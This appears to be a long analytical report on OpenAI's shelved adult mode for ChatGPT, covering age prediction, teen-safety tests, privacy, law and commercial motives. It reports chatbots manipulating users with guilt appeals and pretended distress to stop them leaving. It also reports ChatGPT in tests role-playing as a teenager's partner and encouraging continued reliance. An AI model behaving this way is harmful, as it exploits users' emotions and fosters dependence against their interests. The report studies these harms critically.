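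They then tested these tactics on 3,300 American adults in experiments. Manipulative replies increased people's activity after saying goodbye by up to 14 times, and the experiments show fairly clearly that the replies caused the increase. People stayed out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment. This weakens the autonomy argument's usual assumption that people keep using a product because they like it. The trial by Kirk and colleagues also weakens that assumption, since some people came to want the chatbot more as they liked it less.

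Defenders of adult mode have a good answer to part of this. De Freitas and colleagues deliberately studied companion apps rather than general assistants such as ChatGPT, and did not test erotica. Nothing in the Naughty chats strings suggests guilt trips, and Altman had denied that OpenAI was "usage-maxxing". Television dramas and video games also hold people's attention, and few people think this cancels an adult's consent to watch or play. In the same experiments, manipulation also made people more inclined to quit the app and criticise it to others, so it can backfire on a company.

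A company can remove the manipulation and leave the erotica, and De Freitas argues for roughly this approach. He thinks attachment to a chatbot can be good for people, and that designers should keep the features that make it reliable and comforting while dropping guilt appeals, pretended distress and abrupt changes. On this view, the council's fear of dependence was a reason for better design more than for a ban.

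But Kirk and colleagues' warm chatbots increased users' attachment just by being friendly, without being designed to stop anyone from leaving. If the same holds for erotica, some users would still have become dependent on something that did them no good, even if OpenAI had removed every message that made them feel guilty for leaving. The company would also have had a reason not to look closely for this harm, since Altman had suggested, according to The Decoder, that erotic content would boost growth and revenue.

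The disagreement is narrower than Altman's slogan suggests, because he accepted that OpenAI should step in during a crisis and care about users' long-term goals. Those goals can conflict with what a user asks for in the moment. Someone who hopes to find a partner, for example, may choose the chatbot every evening for a year. OpenAI's spokeswoman said ChatGPT would encourage users to seek real-world relationships, which is already mildly paternalistic but probably right.

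Consent also depends on knowing the risks, and in early 2026 OpenAI had little to tell users about the risks of erotica in particular. It could easily have identified some of them by running the farewell audit on adult mode before launch. The audit needed only a language model to simulate a user, and OpenAI could have had that simulated user say goodbye halfway through a love scene.

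## Age checks, minors and private data

The argument from consent applies only to adults, so adult mode depended on OpenAI being able to tell adults from minors. The company's expert council and others doubted that it could keep minors out. The week Altman announced the plan, Mark Cuban said it could "backfire hard" because parents would not trust OpenAI's age filters, according to *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’* (Nolan, 2025). The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer regulator, had already opened an inquiry into how chatbots interact with minors.

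Little research exists on how sexual chats with an AI affect young people. JCOTS, a commission that advises the Virginia legislature on technology, concluded in *AI Chatbots* (2026) that the scientific evidence on minors and chatbots of any kind is limited. Most people would refuse erotica to a 13-year-old even without such evidence. The case is less obvious for a 17-year-old, who can probably borrow an explicit romance novel from the local library. But Altman and his critics agreed on a minimum age of 18, and argued over whether OpenAI could enforce it.

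### How ChatGPT sorts users by age

A company can ask users for a birth date, estimate their age from their behavior, or demand proof such as a driving licence. JCOTS calls these attestation, estimation and verification. OpenAI uses all three. It began rolling out the estimation software on 20 January 2026, about five weeks before the Naughty chats strings came to light, and described the process in *Our approach to age prediction* (2026):

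1. The user states an age. Anyone who admits to being under 18 at sign-up gets extra protections automatically.
2. Software estimates whether the account belongs to a minor, whatever age the user gave. It considers how long the account has existed, the times of day when the person is active, patterns of use over time and the stated age.
3. If OpenAI is not confident about the user's age, or has incomplete information, it defaults to the under-18 version of ChatGPT.
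4. An adult who ends up there by mistake can appeal by sending a selfie to Persona, an outside company that verifies identities.

According to OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the general topics a person talks about also count as a signal of age, and an account that started in the adult version can move to the teenage one later. Depending on the country, Persona may ask for a live selfie, a government identity document or both. Once Persona confirms that someone is an adult, OpenAI stops estimating that person's age.

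The under-18 version of ChatGPT reduces exposure to several kinds of content, including sexual, romantic and violent role-play. When OpenAI introduced age prediction, a mistake in either direction did fairly little harm. An adult misclassified as a minor lost access to some content until they appealed, and a teenager misclassified as an adult got the ordinary version, which still refused most erotica. Adult mode would have made misclassifying a teenager more serious.

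The cautious default is sensible, but it helps only when the software rates a user's age as uncertain. It may classify a 16-year-old as clearly an adult if they claim to be 25 and mostly ask about tax and car insurance.

OpenAI might not have relied on age estimation for Naughty chats. If the leaked string about age verification was literally accurate, everyone who wanted the setting would have had to send Persona a selfie or a document. If Android Authority guessed right, only adults whom the software had misjudged as minors would have had to do so. The two designs would have let in very different numbers of minors.

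### The 12% error rate

In March 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's system had at one point misclassified minors as adults about 12% of the time. Engadget combined this with an estimate of around 100 million teenage users a week and concluded that the error would have meant "millions of minors accessing erotic chats".

If the 12% rate applied to all 100 million minors, the software would have taken 12 million of them for adults. That figure doesn't measure how many would have used erotica, since a misjudged teenager would still have had to want it, switch on the setting, ask for it and get past any separate check OpenAI required.

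Suppose one in ten of the 12 million minors had tried to use the setting. With no further check, 1.2 million would have got in. A selfie check that stopped nine in ten of them would have reduced that to 120,000. Both rates are invented, but the difference shows how much depended on the design, which OpenAI never explained.

The 12 million could also be too high if it includes teenagers who state their real age, since they get the protections whatever the software predicts. It is not clear whether the Journal's figure left them out. On the other hand, the error rate might have risen after a launch, because teenagers have little reason to fool the software just to use the ordinary ChatGPT. With erotica on offer, more of them would have lied about their age or borrowed an older brother's account.

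OpenAI could have lowered the reported 12% rate of minors classed as adults by treating more doubtful accounts as minors, but more adults would then have had to prove their age. If 100 million of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users were under 18, about 700 million were adults. The table below uses a hypothetical 5% rate of adults wrongly classed as minors.

| | Treated as under 18 | Treated as adults | Total |
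|---|---|---|---|
| Minors | 88 million | 12 million | 100 million |
| Adults | 35 million | 665 million | 700 million |
| All users | 123 million | 677 million | 800 million |

In this example, OpenAI would have asked 35 million adults for a selfie or an identity document. The software was right about 95% of adults, but ChatGPT has so many more adult users than young ones that the misclassified adults would have made up more than a quarter of the under-18 group. If OpenAI had halved the error rate for minors to 6%, and in doing so doubled the rate for adults to 10%, it would have caught 6 million more minors and inconvenienced another 35 million adults.

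The actual trade-off depends on how well the signals separate a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old, who may keep similar hours and have similar homework. Many of the 12% were probably close to 18, which would make the figure somewhat less alarming, but the published accounts don't break it down by age.

According to Engadget, OpenAI replied that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system would be foolproof. The company is right that no system is foolproof, but its claim about industry standards is hard to assess without knowing which standard it meant. A standard that is good enough for hiding gory pictures may not be good enough for erotica.

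A better defence of adult mode is that teenagers can already find free pornography, including video, elsewhere, so an age check that missed some minors would have added little to what they could see. This argument is fairly persuasive about explicit material, but less so about a chatbot that can play a lover and respond to them, in an app that many parents had allowed for homework.

### ChatGPT for Teens and the October tests

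OpenAI launched a fuller set of protections, called ChatGPT for Teens, on 18 August 2026, nearly five months after it put adult mode on hold. The protections consist of settings, filters and screens inside the ordinary app. According to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI applies them automatically to users who say they are between 13 and 17 or whom its software estimates to be under 18. OpenAI's rules for the teen version prohibit romantic language and sexual role-play, and ChatGPT is not supposed to encourage emotional dependence.

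The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the American nonprofit Common Sense Media, welcomed the idea of a separate experience for minors but wanted evidence that it worked. On the day of the launch, Torney and Radesky asked in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* how well OpenAI was detecting teenagers who were logged out or had given a false age.

Between July and September, the institute's staff tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts, about half of them before the launch and half after. Its full report, *ChatGPT for Teens*, rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18.

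That rating might suggest that ChatGPT was writing erotica for children, but it wasn't. It refused every romantic or sexual role-play prompt in the tests, both before and after the launch. The rating came mainly from failures in a crisis. After the launch ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the referrals to help that psychiatrists had judged necessary, and more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents produced no alerts during explicit conversations about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. (OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. The institute said that some of its accounts had been.)

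Robbie Torney, who runs Common Sense Media's AI programmes, told Harrison Dupré that the new version "isn't actually acting that differently" from the old one (*OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, 2026). The similarity was welcome in the case of sexual role-play, which both versions refused.

The testers' chats suggest that OpenAI had been more successful at keeping sex away from teenagers than at stopping ChatGPT from acting as their partner or friend. ChatGPT turned down "I want to kiss you", but when a tester asked "Are you cheating on me?" it answered as though it were the tester's partner. When another tester confessed to a crush, it said it couldn't return the feeling, then offered to keep chatting "in a friendly way". When a tester reported that friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it took the concern seriously but added, "You don't have to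 stop talking to me."

These results all come from accounts whose owners had said they were teenagers. To test what happens when teenagers lie about their age, the institute's staff registered several accounts as 19-year-olds and then wrote as young teenagers. Over seven days they sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, during and after school hours, about puberty, locker combinations, summer camp and middle-school homework. None of the accounts moved to the teenage version, even when testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it in its reply.

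This is the most worrying result in the report for anyone judging adult mode. It doesn't give an error rate to compare with the 12%, because the institute used only a few accounts, all in the San Francisco area. Software that looks for patterns over time may also need more than a week, and adult testers working through a list of prompts may not behave much like a child. But OpenAI had promised to default to the safer version when its information was incomplete, and it can't have known much about an account only a few days old. The stated age of 19 seems to have outweighed everything else. If Naughty chats had launched with age estimation as its only check, a 13-year-old might have reached it by entering a false birth date.

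Parents could have done little about this. They can link their account only to accounts they know about, and OpenAI's alerts cover self-harm, suicide, violence and eating disorders but not sexual conversations.

According to the institute's summary, *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, dated 7 October 2026, the institute's funders include philanthropists and makers of some of the products it evaluates, though it says it keeps full editorial independence. The institute also let OpenAI check a draft for factual errors. A more ordinary weakness is that it didn't calculate how often its reviewers agreed. That matters for judgements about tone, but hardly for whether an account changed from one version to the other.

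### OpenAI's own scores

OpenAI publishes a safety report, called a system card, with each major model. The card for the August update of *GPT-5.6* (2026) was the first with separate scores for users under 18. The maximum score is 1, and a higher score means the model followed OpenAI's rules for teenagers more closely.

| Model | Sexual content, under 18 | Emotional reliance, under 18 |
|---|---|---|
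| GPT-5.5 Instant, original | 0.888 | 0.927 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 0.962 | 0.937 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 0.971 | 0.921 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | 0.984 | 0.927 |

OpenAI chose difficult examples from real conversations, so a score of 0.971 doesn't mean that about 3% of teenagers' chats go wrong. It also found no statistically significant difference between the GPT-5.6 models and the GPT-5.5 versions, so the apparent progress on sexual content may be partly chance. There was no sign of progress on emotional reliance. These results fit the institute's finding that ChatGPT kept to its limits on sexual content but still talked like a friend.

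GPT-6 Astra followed in September. In its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports that the model applies the limits for under-18s more consistently than GPT-5.6 Sol. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and the October card for *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) both include separate sections on young users, a practice OpenAI began in August.

These tests measure how a model behaves when OpenAI believes that the user is a minor. They can't show how often that belief is correct, and a 14-year-old using an adult account wouldn't benefit even if the model scored perfectly.

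In August 2026 such a 14-year-old still had some protection, because OpenAI was blocking graphic erotica for everyone. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored lower than the previous model on the general test for prohibited sexual content (0.914 against 0.970, where higher is better), and OpenAI relied on an extra filter to stop "graphic erotic content" from reaching users. To launch adult mode, the company would presumably have had to relax that filter for adults who turned on the setting. A minor with access to the setting would have lost the filter's protection too.

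### Who would hold the data

Stricter checks would have kept more minors out, but they would also have required more people to identify themselves before asking for erotica. Critics feared that one company would hold both proof of identity and a record of sexual fantasies, a worry Reddit users had raised when the strings leaked. Someone who obtained both could blackmail a user or reveal that he was gay.

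OpenAI says that Persona deletes the selfie or document within seven days of an age check, and that OpenAI receives only a birth date or an age estimate. If both companies follow this policy, OpenAI would never have had a passport scan to store with the chats. Users would still have had to trust Persona for up to a week, with no practical way to confirm the deletion.

OpenAI can usually identify a user without seeing a passport. An account normally requires an email address, a subscription requires payment details, and people mention their names, employers and children in passing. A leak of erotic chats could therefore identify many users who had never proved their age. The age check would have added to this risk, for example by creating a record of which verified adults had turned the setting on, but most of the danger came from the conversations.

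What OpenAI does with conversations is therefore at least as important as what Persona does with selfies. The institute's affiliate Common Sense Privacy went through more than 31 of the company's policies and official documents, and the Youth AI Safety Institute reported several findings that apply to adults as well as teenagers:

- OpenAI can use chats to train its models unless the user opts out.
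- A request to delete data affects only future training.
- Personalised advertising can draw on chats and on ChatGPT's memory of the user, although OpenAI says that it doesn't share this data directly with advertisers and that people can turn the feature off.

This was the position in autumn 2026. OpenAI might have set tighter rules for adult mode, such as excluding erotic chats from training and advertising, or deleting them after a short time unless the user chose to keep them. The leaked strings contain nothing about such rules.

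Estimating ages also intrudes on privacy, because the software has to examine adults' habits and topics of conversation to find the teenagers. Adults who dislike this can verify their age with Persona instead, if that option is available for their account, but that means showing their face to another company. They can also write to OpenAI to object.

In October 2025, Altman said that ChatGPT would "prioritize safety over privacy and freedom for teenagers" while giving adults more autonomy, as Nolan reported. But OpenAI can't apply different policies to teenagers and adults until it has collected enough information about all its users to tell the two groups apart.

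### The law on written erotica

British law did not clearly require an age check for a text-only adult mode. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires services that publish or host pornography to keep children out with effective age checks, but it exempts text-only pornography from this requirement, as Weatherbed had noted. A single explicit picture would have changed the legal position, so OpenAI had a legal reason as well as an ethical one to keep the mode text-only.

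The United States has no national rule of this kind, and state laws differ. One of the best known is a Texas law that the Supreme Court upheld in June 2025 in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*. It requires commercial websites to verify users' ages if more than a third of their material is sexual and harmful to minors. Unlike the British law, it does not clearly exempt text, and a court might decide that it covers written descriptions of sex. ChatGPT would probably still have fallen well below the threshold, since most people use it for other things. It is also unclear how to calculate that share for a service that writes each reply on request.

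California's 2025 law on companion chatbots took a different approach. When a company knows that a user is a minor, it must take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to take part in sexual conduct. The law is also stricter about pictures than about stories.

These rules may soon change. By the end of July 2026, according to JCOTS, American states had introduced almost 100 chatbot bills that year and 16 states had passed laws, ten of which contained provisions for minors. Most of the new laws deal with emotional dependence, self-harm and delusional thinking. JCOTS advised Virginia to regulate how companies design chatbots rather than what the chatbots write about, and saw no useful legal distinction between products sold as companions and general chatbots used as companions. Under such a law, whether ChatGPT tried to keep a teenager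 talking late at night would matter more than how explicit its love scenes were.

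## What the plan was taken to say about OpenAI's direction

Many critics cared less about the erotica than about why OpenAI wanted to offer it. They said the company loosened its rules because it was losing money and intimate chats kept people in the app for longer. Android Authority's "first step" headline fitted this account, because a company that relaxes its rules for money has a reason to relax them again.

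### The case that money was behind it

OpenAI needed money, but so do most AI start-ups, so this doesn't explain why it turned to sex in particular. In October 2025 O'Brien reported that OpenAI was losing more money than it made while trying to justify a valuation of $500 billion. *Mark Cuban warns that OpenAI's new plan to allow adults-only erotica* (Roytburg, 2025) cited Deutsche Bank research which found that European demand for OpenAI subscriptions had been flat and that spending on ChatGPT had "stalled". According to *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (Axios, 2026), Altman announced the feature amid reports that people were spending less time on ChatGPT.

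To judge OpenAI's direction, critics went back to an August 2025 interview that 404 Media's *OpenAI Catches Up to AI Market Reality* quotes at length. The YouTuber Cleo Abram asked Altman for a decision that had been best for the world but not for winning the AI race. He said that OpenAI could do things to grow faster and "get more time in ChatGPT", but that they would conflict with its long-term goal of staying aligned with its users. He said he was proud of how little the company got distracted, though "sometimes we do get tempted". When Abram pressed him for an example, he thought for five seconds and said, "Well, we haven't put a sex bot avatar in ChatGPT yet." When she suggested that one would get people to spend more time there, he replied, "Apparently, it does."

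Two months after the interview, Sam Altman promised erotica. *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) contrasted the promise with the interview, and 404 Media called the promise a "blatant hail mary cash grab".

The contrast is a little less damning than it looks, because a sex bot avatar is an animated character like Grok's Ani, while OpenAI was planning text. The company had also written in February 2025 that it was looking into how to allow erotica, so Altman broke no promise in October. But he objected to the avatar because it would raise usage at the expense of what users really want, and that objection also applies to erotic role-play. The interview is good evidence that he knew sexual products hold people's attention and saw this as a temptation, but it can't show that he later gave in to it.

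According to The Decoder, the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman had suggested erotic content would boost growth and revenue. The Decoder does not quote him or describe the occasion, so the remark is hard to assess. Still, it is the only evidence that ties his support for erotica, as opposed to avatars, directly to money.

There was some demand. Quiroz-Gutierrez cited a Vantage Point Counseling Services survey of 1,012 American adults, in which nearly one in three reported having had an intimate or romantic relationship with a chatbot. Axios cited Brigham Young University's Wheatley Institute, which found that about one in five adults had chatted with an AI to simulate a romantic partner. Much of the gap is probably due to the wording of the questions. Axios also noted that the biggest porn site had 3.3 billion page views in February 2026, compared with 1.2 billion for Netflix. But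 people don't pay for most of what they look at on porn sites, and page views are a poor measure of Netflix use because one view can last two hours.

Rivals were already serving this demand. Musk's company xAI had two popular sexually explicit chatbots, according to Abram Brown's column *OpenAI's Erotica Experiment Won't Last* (The Information, 2025). Brown guessed that Altman wanted a quick lift in subscriptions and engagement before OpenAI sold shares to the public, and would also enjoy taking users from Musk. 404 Media noted that people were also using Claude and Google's Gemini for sexual role-play, whether or not the rules allowed it. On this account, OpenAI's motive was still commercial but more defensive, because it was catching up with its rivals.

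It is less clear that erotica would have made money. Zilan Qian, the Oxford researcher whom O'Brien interviewed, expected it to bring OpenAI "quick money". But at a flat monthly price, an extra hour of chat uses computing power without directly bringing in revenue. OpenAI makes money from that hour only if it leads someone to start or keep a subscription, or if the company can sell advertising beside it.

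O'Brien's own example of a company that tried the adult market is discouraging. Civitai, a site for AI-generated art, allowed mature content from the start because people wanted it. It then became a hub for fake pornographic images of celebrities, and credit card processors put pressure on it. In 2025 it blocked users from making deepfakes of real people, and engagement fell afterward. Civitai dealt in images, so OpenAI would have avoided the worst of these problems with text. But OpenAI would still have had to satisfy banks and business customers, and it could have lost many more of them than Civitai could.

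Mark Cuban thought the plan would lose OpenAI money. He predicted that parents who didn't trust the age checks would "push their kids to every other LLM" (large language model). Qian also disliked the plan, but expected it to prop up the business.

In a post that 404 Media quoted, Amanda Askell, who works on the philosophical side of alignment at Anthropic, said that people often conflate AI erotica with AI romance and that romance worried her more, mostly because it would make users "pretty vulnerable to the AI company in many ways". Her distinction improves the commercial argument. Users who want a sex scene can get it from whichever chatbot is cheapest, but those who love a particular chatbot will probably put up with a price rise because they can't easily leave, as the people who grieved for GPT-4o found. If OpenAI wanted dependable revenue, the friendlier personality was more likely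 to provide it than the erotica.

### OpenAI's denial

Altman's denial that OpenAI was "usage-maxxing" applied only to the friendlier personality. Fortune (2025) reported that he defended erotica on the principle of treating adults like adults, and denied that it was a retreat from mental health safeguards. He did not deny as explicitly that the erotica was meant to increase usage, though the commercial temptation there was probably weaker than for the personality.

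The timing gives some support to the appeal to freedom, because OpenAI first raised the idea publicly in May 2024, well over a year before reports of stalling subscriptions.

The announcement also looks too clumsy for a growth campaign. Semafor's *OpenAI reverses policy to allow erotica on ChatGPT* (2025) reported that the mention of erotica was off-hand and surprised the company's PR team, and that several people said nobody had planned it. The Decoder reported that Altman gave employees no warning. A company that expects a new product to rescue its revenue would normally tell the people who have to sell it. But this evidence tells us more about the post than about the product, which engineers had to plan and build however Altman announced it.

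O'Brien also noted that the day before the announcement, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have kept minors away from any chatbot that might foreseeably have erotic conversations with them. The technology industry had lobbied hard against the bill. The veto made an erotic ChatGPT legally safer in OpenAI's home state, but O'Brien reported no link between the two events, and Semafor's account of an unplanned remark makes one less likely.

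Altman may well have both believed in the principle and hoped for the revenue. Separating the two motives would require a case where they favored different decisions, and there was none until March 2026.

### The dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister

In February 2026, shortly before the strings came to light, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy. She had led work on the rules for ChatGPT's behavior and how the company enforced them.

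Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague* summarised the Journal's report that OpenAI had dismissed a safety vice president in early January, citing sex discrimination against a male colleague. She told the newspaper the accusation was "absolutely false". The Journal's anonymous sources said she had opposed adult mode before her dismissal. OpenAI said she had "made valuable contributions" and that her departure "was not related to any issue she raised" while she worked there.

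Some commentators drew a connection anyway. TechRadar called the timing "difficult to ignore" and wrote that Altman's promise of a responsible adult mode risked looking hollow.

The timing is weak evidence that she lost her job over adult mode. People inside OpenAI argued about it from October until March, so almost any critic who left in those months would have left soon after objecting. Nobody outside the company can check the allegation against her, and neither Gizmodo nor TechRadar quotes her as saying that adult mode was the reason. If the Journal's sources are right about her views, the plan's opponents included the executive in charge of ChatGPT's rules.

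A second departure is better evidence of dissent because the employee gave his own reason. Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* reports that a senior employee quit over the feature and told the Financial Times that AI "shouldn't replace your friends or your family". He objected to AI companionship and doesn't seem to have mentioned pornography.

### The delay and the shelving

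Eleven days after Android Authority's article, OpenAI delayed adult mode again. In a 9 March statement that Futurism quoted, the company said it wanted to focus on work that was "a higher priority for more users right now", such as making ChatGPT more intelligent and more personalised. The company said it still believed in treating adults like adults, "but getting the experience right will take more time". Android Authority accepted this explanation and told readers that the team didn't appear to be running into problems.

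The feature was delayed. Later that month, the Journal reported that internal concerns and technical challenges had also contributed to the delay, according to The Decoder. On 26 March, after a report in the Financial Times, OpenAI confirmed that it had put the feature on hold indefinitely.

The reasons for not launching changed as the months went by:

| Date | Who gave the reason | Reason |
|---|---|---|
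| December 2025 | OpenAI | Age prediction had to improve first |
| 9 March 2026 | OpenAI | Other work mattered to more users |
| Late March 2026 | OpenAI, to the Financial Times | Too little "empirical evidence" about erotic chats and attachment; a wish to drop "side quests" |
| Late March 2026 | Unnamed people, to the Financial Times | Objections from staff and investors; trouble training the models |

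These reasons are compatible, and a company doesn't have to publish its internal arguments. But readers who relied on the 9 March statement would not have known how much trouble the project was in.

The Financial Times also reported the project's internal name, "Citron mode". The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* adds that the name appeared in ChatGPT's app code along with an age check for users over 18. Users would presumably have seen the mode labeled "Naughty chats".

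The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) gives the fullest account of the training problem. OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and its engineers found it harder than expected to make them produce it reliably. When the engineers used datasets that included sexual material, the models also wrote scenes of incest and bestiality, which were difficult to filter out. The Next Web calls these scenarios illegal, but fiction about such acts is often legal even though the acts themselves are illegal in many places, so OpenAI's problem was partly one of taste and reputation.

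Filtering would be difficult because two sex scenes can use almost the same words, and only a detail from much earlier in the story, such as a character's age or two characters being siblings, may make one of them unacceptable. Smaller companies do sell erotic chatbots, so the problem can't be hopeless, but a failure rate that a small company could tolerate would have produced a steady supply of screenshots of the failures at ChatGPT's scale.

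### Why OpenAI dropped the plan

OpenAI's official explanation was that safety required long-term research. The concern was real, and staff and the expert council shared it. But the council had objected in January without changing OpenAI's plans. The lack of evidence wasn't new either, since the 2025 ChatGPT trial that OpenAI helped run hadn't tested erotica. Something else must therefore have changed between January and late March.

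Two people told the Financial Times that some investors had asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside", and The Next Web thought this might have been the decisive objection. Investors had recently seen how badly such a product could go when Grok produced sexualised images. OpenAI also faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and that same week it listed them among the top risks to its business in a document for investors.

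OpenAI also appeared to be preparing to sell shares to the public. "This is not the time when a company wants to spook potential investors," Gus Hurwitz, an academic at the University of Pennsylvania's law school, told Axios. He saw the decision first as "a pure business decision". Jessica Ji, an analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, emphasised public pressure over children's safety and mental health, which she said had been growing since OpenAI announced the plan.

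OpenAI also turned towards business customers. In the week it shelved adult mode, it closed Sora, its video app, and scaled back Instant Checkout, which let people shop inside ChatGPT. Closing Sora cost it a planned $1 billion investment from Disney. According to The Next Web, investors were more interested in a "super app" that would combine ChatGPT with coding assistants. The futurist Tracey Follows told Axios that OpenAI was "in the agent productivity game and not the entertainment content game".

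The other two products had different problems from adult mode. Inquirer noted that people had accused Sora of flooding the internet with low-value video. Sora also used a great deal of computing power for the revenue it brought in. Few people worried that the checkout button would cause emotional dependence. If fears about attachment had been the main cause, we would expect OpenAI to have dropped only adult mode. All three products suffered in the same week, which suggests that OpenAI was cutting back more broadly. But it hadn't given up on consumers. Axios reported that ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users and 50 million consumer subscribers, and the company wanted more of those users to subscribe.

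The clear-out explains the timing best, but it doesn't explain the two earlier postponements, which owe more to the technical problems. By March, OpenAI still couldn't reliably keep its erotic chatbot within the company's own limits, and its age check was error-prone. Fixing both would have taken more engineers' time, for a product that worried staff and that investors thought would earn little. Without those problems, adult mode would probably have launched before the clear-out began.

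Accounts of the shelving call for caution because almost all of them depend on one Financial Times article, which relies on unnamed people. Android Authority, Engadget, Futurism, Inquirer, The Decoder and The Next Web agree largely because they summarise that article. Some of them are also careless. The Next Web dates Sora's closure to Monday, while Axios and Engadget date it to Tuesday. The Next Web also gives OpenAI's valuation as $300 billion, although O'Brien had reported $500 billion five months earlier and The Decoder reported $730 billion that week. These mistakes are small, but they matter because The Next Web is the most detailed source on the training problem.

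OpenAI's decision to shelve adult mode is hard to reconcile with the critics' claim that it wanted "quick money". Investors stood to gain the most from that money, and some of them thought there was little to be made. Critics can reply that commercial pressure also led OpenAI to shelve the feature, which may be true. But if the desire for revenue explains both the announcement and the retreat, it would have explained anything OpenAI did. A more plausible, narrower explanation is that OpenAI turned to consumer products when ChatGPT's growth was slowing, then dropped several of them once business customers looked more profitable. This also fits Sora and Instant Checkout, and it would be wrong if OpenAI revived adult mode while its business sales were booming.

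Shelving the plan also made it possible to distinguish Altman's principle from his company's interests. In early March, OpenAI still said it believed in treating adults like adults. By the end of the month, it had stopped work on the main example of that belief, at least partly for commercial reasons. The principle may have been sincere, but it influenced OpenAI's decisions less than the slogan suggested.

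The Next Web saw some reason for optimism, arguing that lawsuits, investors and dissenting staff were beginning to act as a check on OpenAI, though it doubted how reliable that check was. The doubt seems justified, because investors objected that the likely return was too small for the risk, and they might have accepted the same risks to users for a product with a large upside.

### How the forecasts turned out

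Android Authority's forecast of a "first step" lasted exactly four weeks. The setting it described never launched, and no second step followed. The headline is fair to the work OpenAI had done by February, if a step later taken back still counts as a step. The plan may yet return, but so may any shelved plan, and defending the headline on that basis makes it too vague to be worth much as a prediction.

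Abram Brown made a more accurate prediction in The Information, four months before the leak. He expected Altman to change course again and ban the "smut", probably once politicians had "really turned up the heat", and to get some credit for correcting a mistake. He was right about the reversal, but he thought OpenAI would first use erotica to gain subscribers, who would then stay for other features. OpenAI retreated before anyone could subscribe for the erotica. Politicians also seem to have mattered less than investors, although the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into chatbots and children helped make investors nervous about the whole area.

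Cuban's prediction that parents would abandon ChatGPT was never tested. Semafor predicted that OpenAI would never let people make erotica with Sora because it would be toxic for the brand. That was correct, but for an unexpected reason, as Sora soon became unavailable.

### The position in December 2026

By early December 2026, OpenAI had still not launched adult mode or given a date for it. In September, A Crítica described the idea as postponed but not cancelled. ChatGPT would discuss sex education, relationships and sexual health, but could refuse requests for explicit scenes.

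The argument about money continued after OpenAI dropped the feature. When the company launched its version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, Elgan called it an admission that OpenAI knew its chatbot was harmful, how to make it less so, and that "harms are profitable". The launch doesn't show why OpenAI leaves features such as the chatbot's claims to have feelings switched on for adults, because a company that respected adults' choices could easily end up with the same design as one that wanted their money.

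Some coarser language did reach users that month by another route. In TechRadar's *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs*, Graham Barlow describes chatting about the anime series *Jujutsu Kaisen* when ChatGPT used the f-word to describe how awful a character's actions were. He had said nothing stronger than "God damn". His colleagues had noticed similar outbursts, and a quick search turned up two Reddit threads about them.

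Barlow traced the change to the Model Spec, which OpenAI had updated that week. Viltovsky's *ChatGPT начал ругаться матом*, on the Russian site Lifehacker, relayed Barlow's explanation that ChatGPT avoids profanity by default, but the context or tone of a conversation can override this without an explicit request. For example, a user who asks it to talk like a pirate has implicitly asked for some swearing. Barlow had been complaining passionately about characters he disliked, and ChatGPT joined in. Some Reddit users said it copied their own style, while one insisted that they had never sworn at it.

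Hi-News.ru's *ChatGPT внезапно начал материться. Что с ним произошло?* (2026) reported that the swearing coincided with free users getting a new model, GPT-5.6 Luna, but OpenAI had not confirmed a connection. Other models swear too. TechSpot's *Newer AI models are swearing more, and it usually means they're failing*, from November, quotes Connor Frank, who wrote a report on the subject for the testing company Vals, as saying, "Models swear when stuck, and mostly to themselves." This doesn't explain Barlow's experience, which happened in a friendly chat about television, but it does show that a model can start swearing more without anyone building an adult mode.

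The leaked description of Naughty chats had promised "spicier" language only to adults who turned on a setting and asked for it. ChatGPT swore in its replies to Barlow though he had done neither. But swearing is very different from erotica. OpenAI treated the two alike in the first draft of its Model Spec but no longer does. By August 2026, its rules allowed ChatGPT some swearing, while a filter still blocked graphic erotica for everyone.
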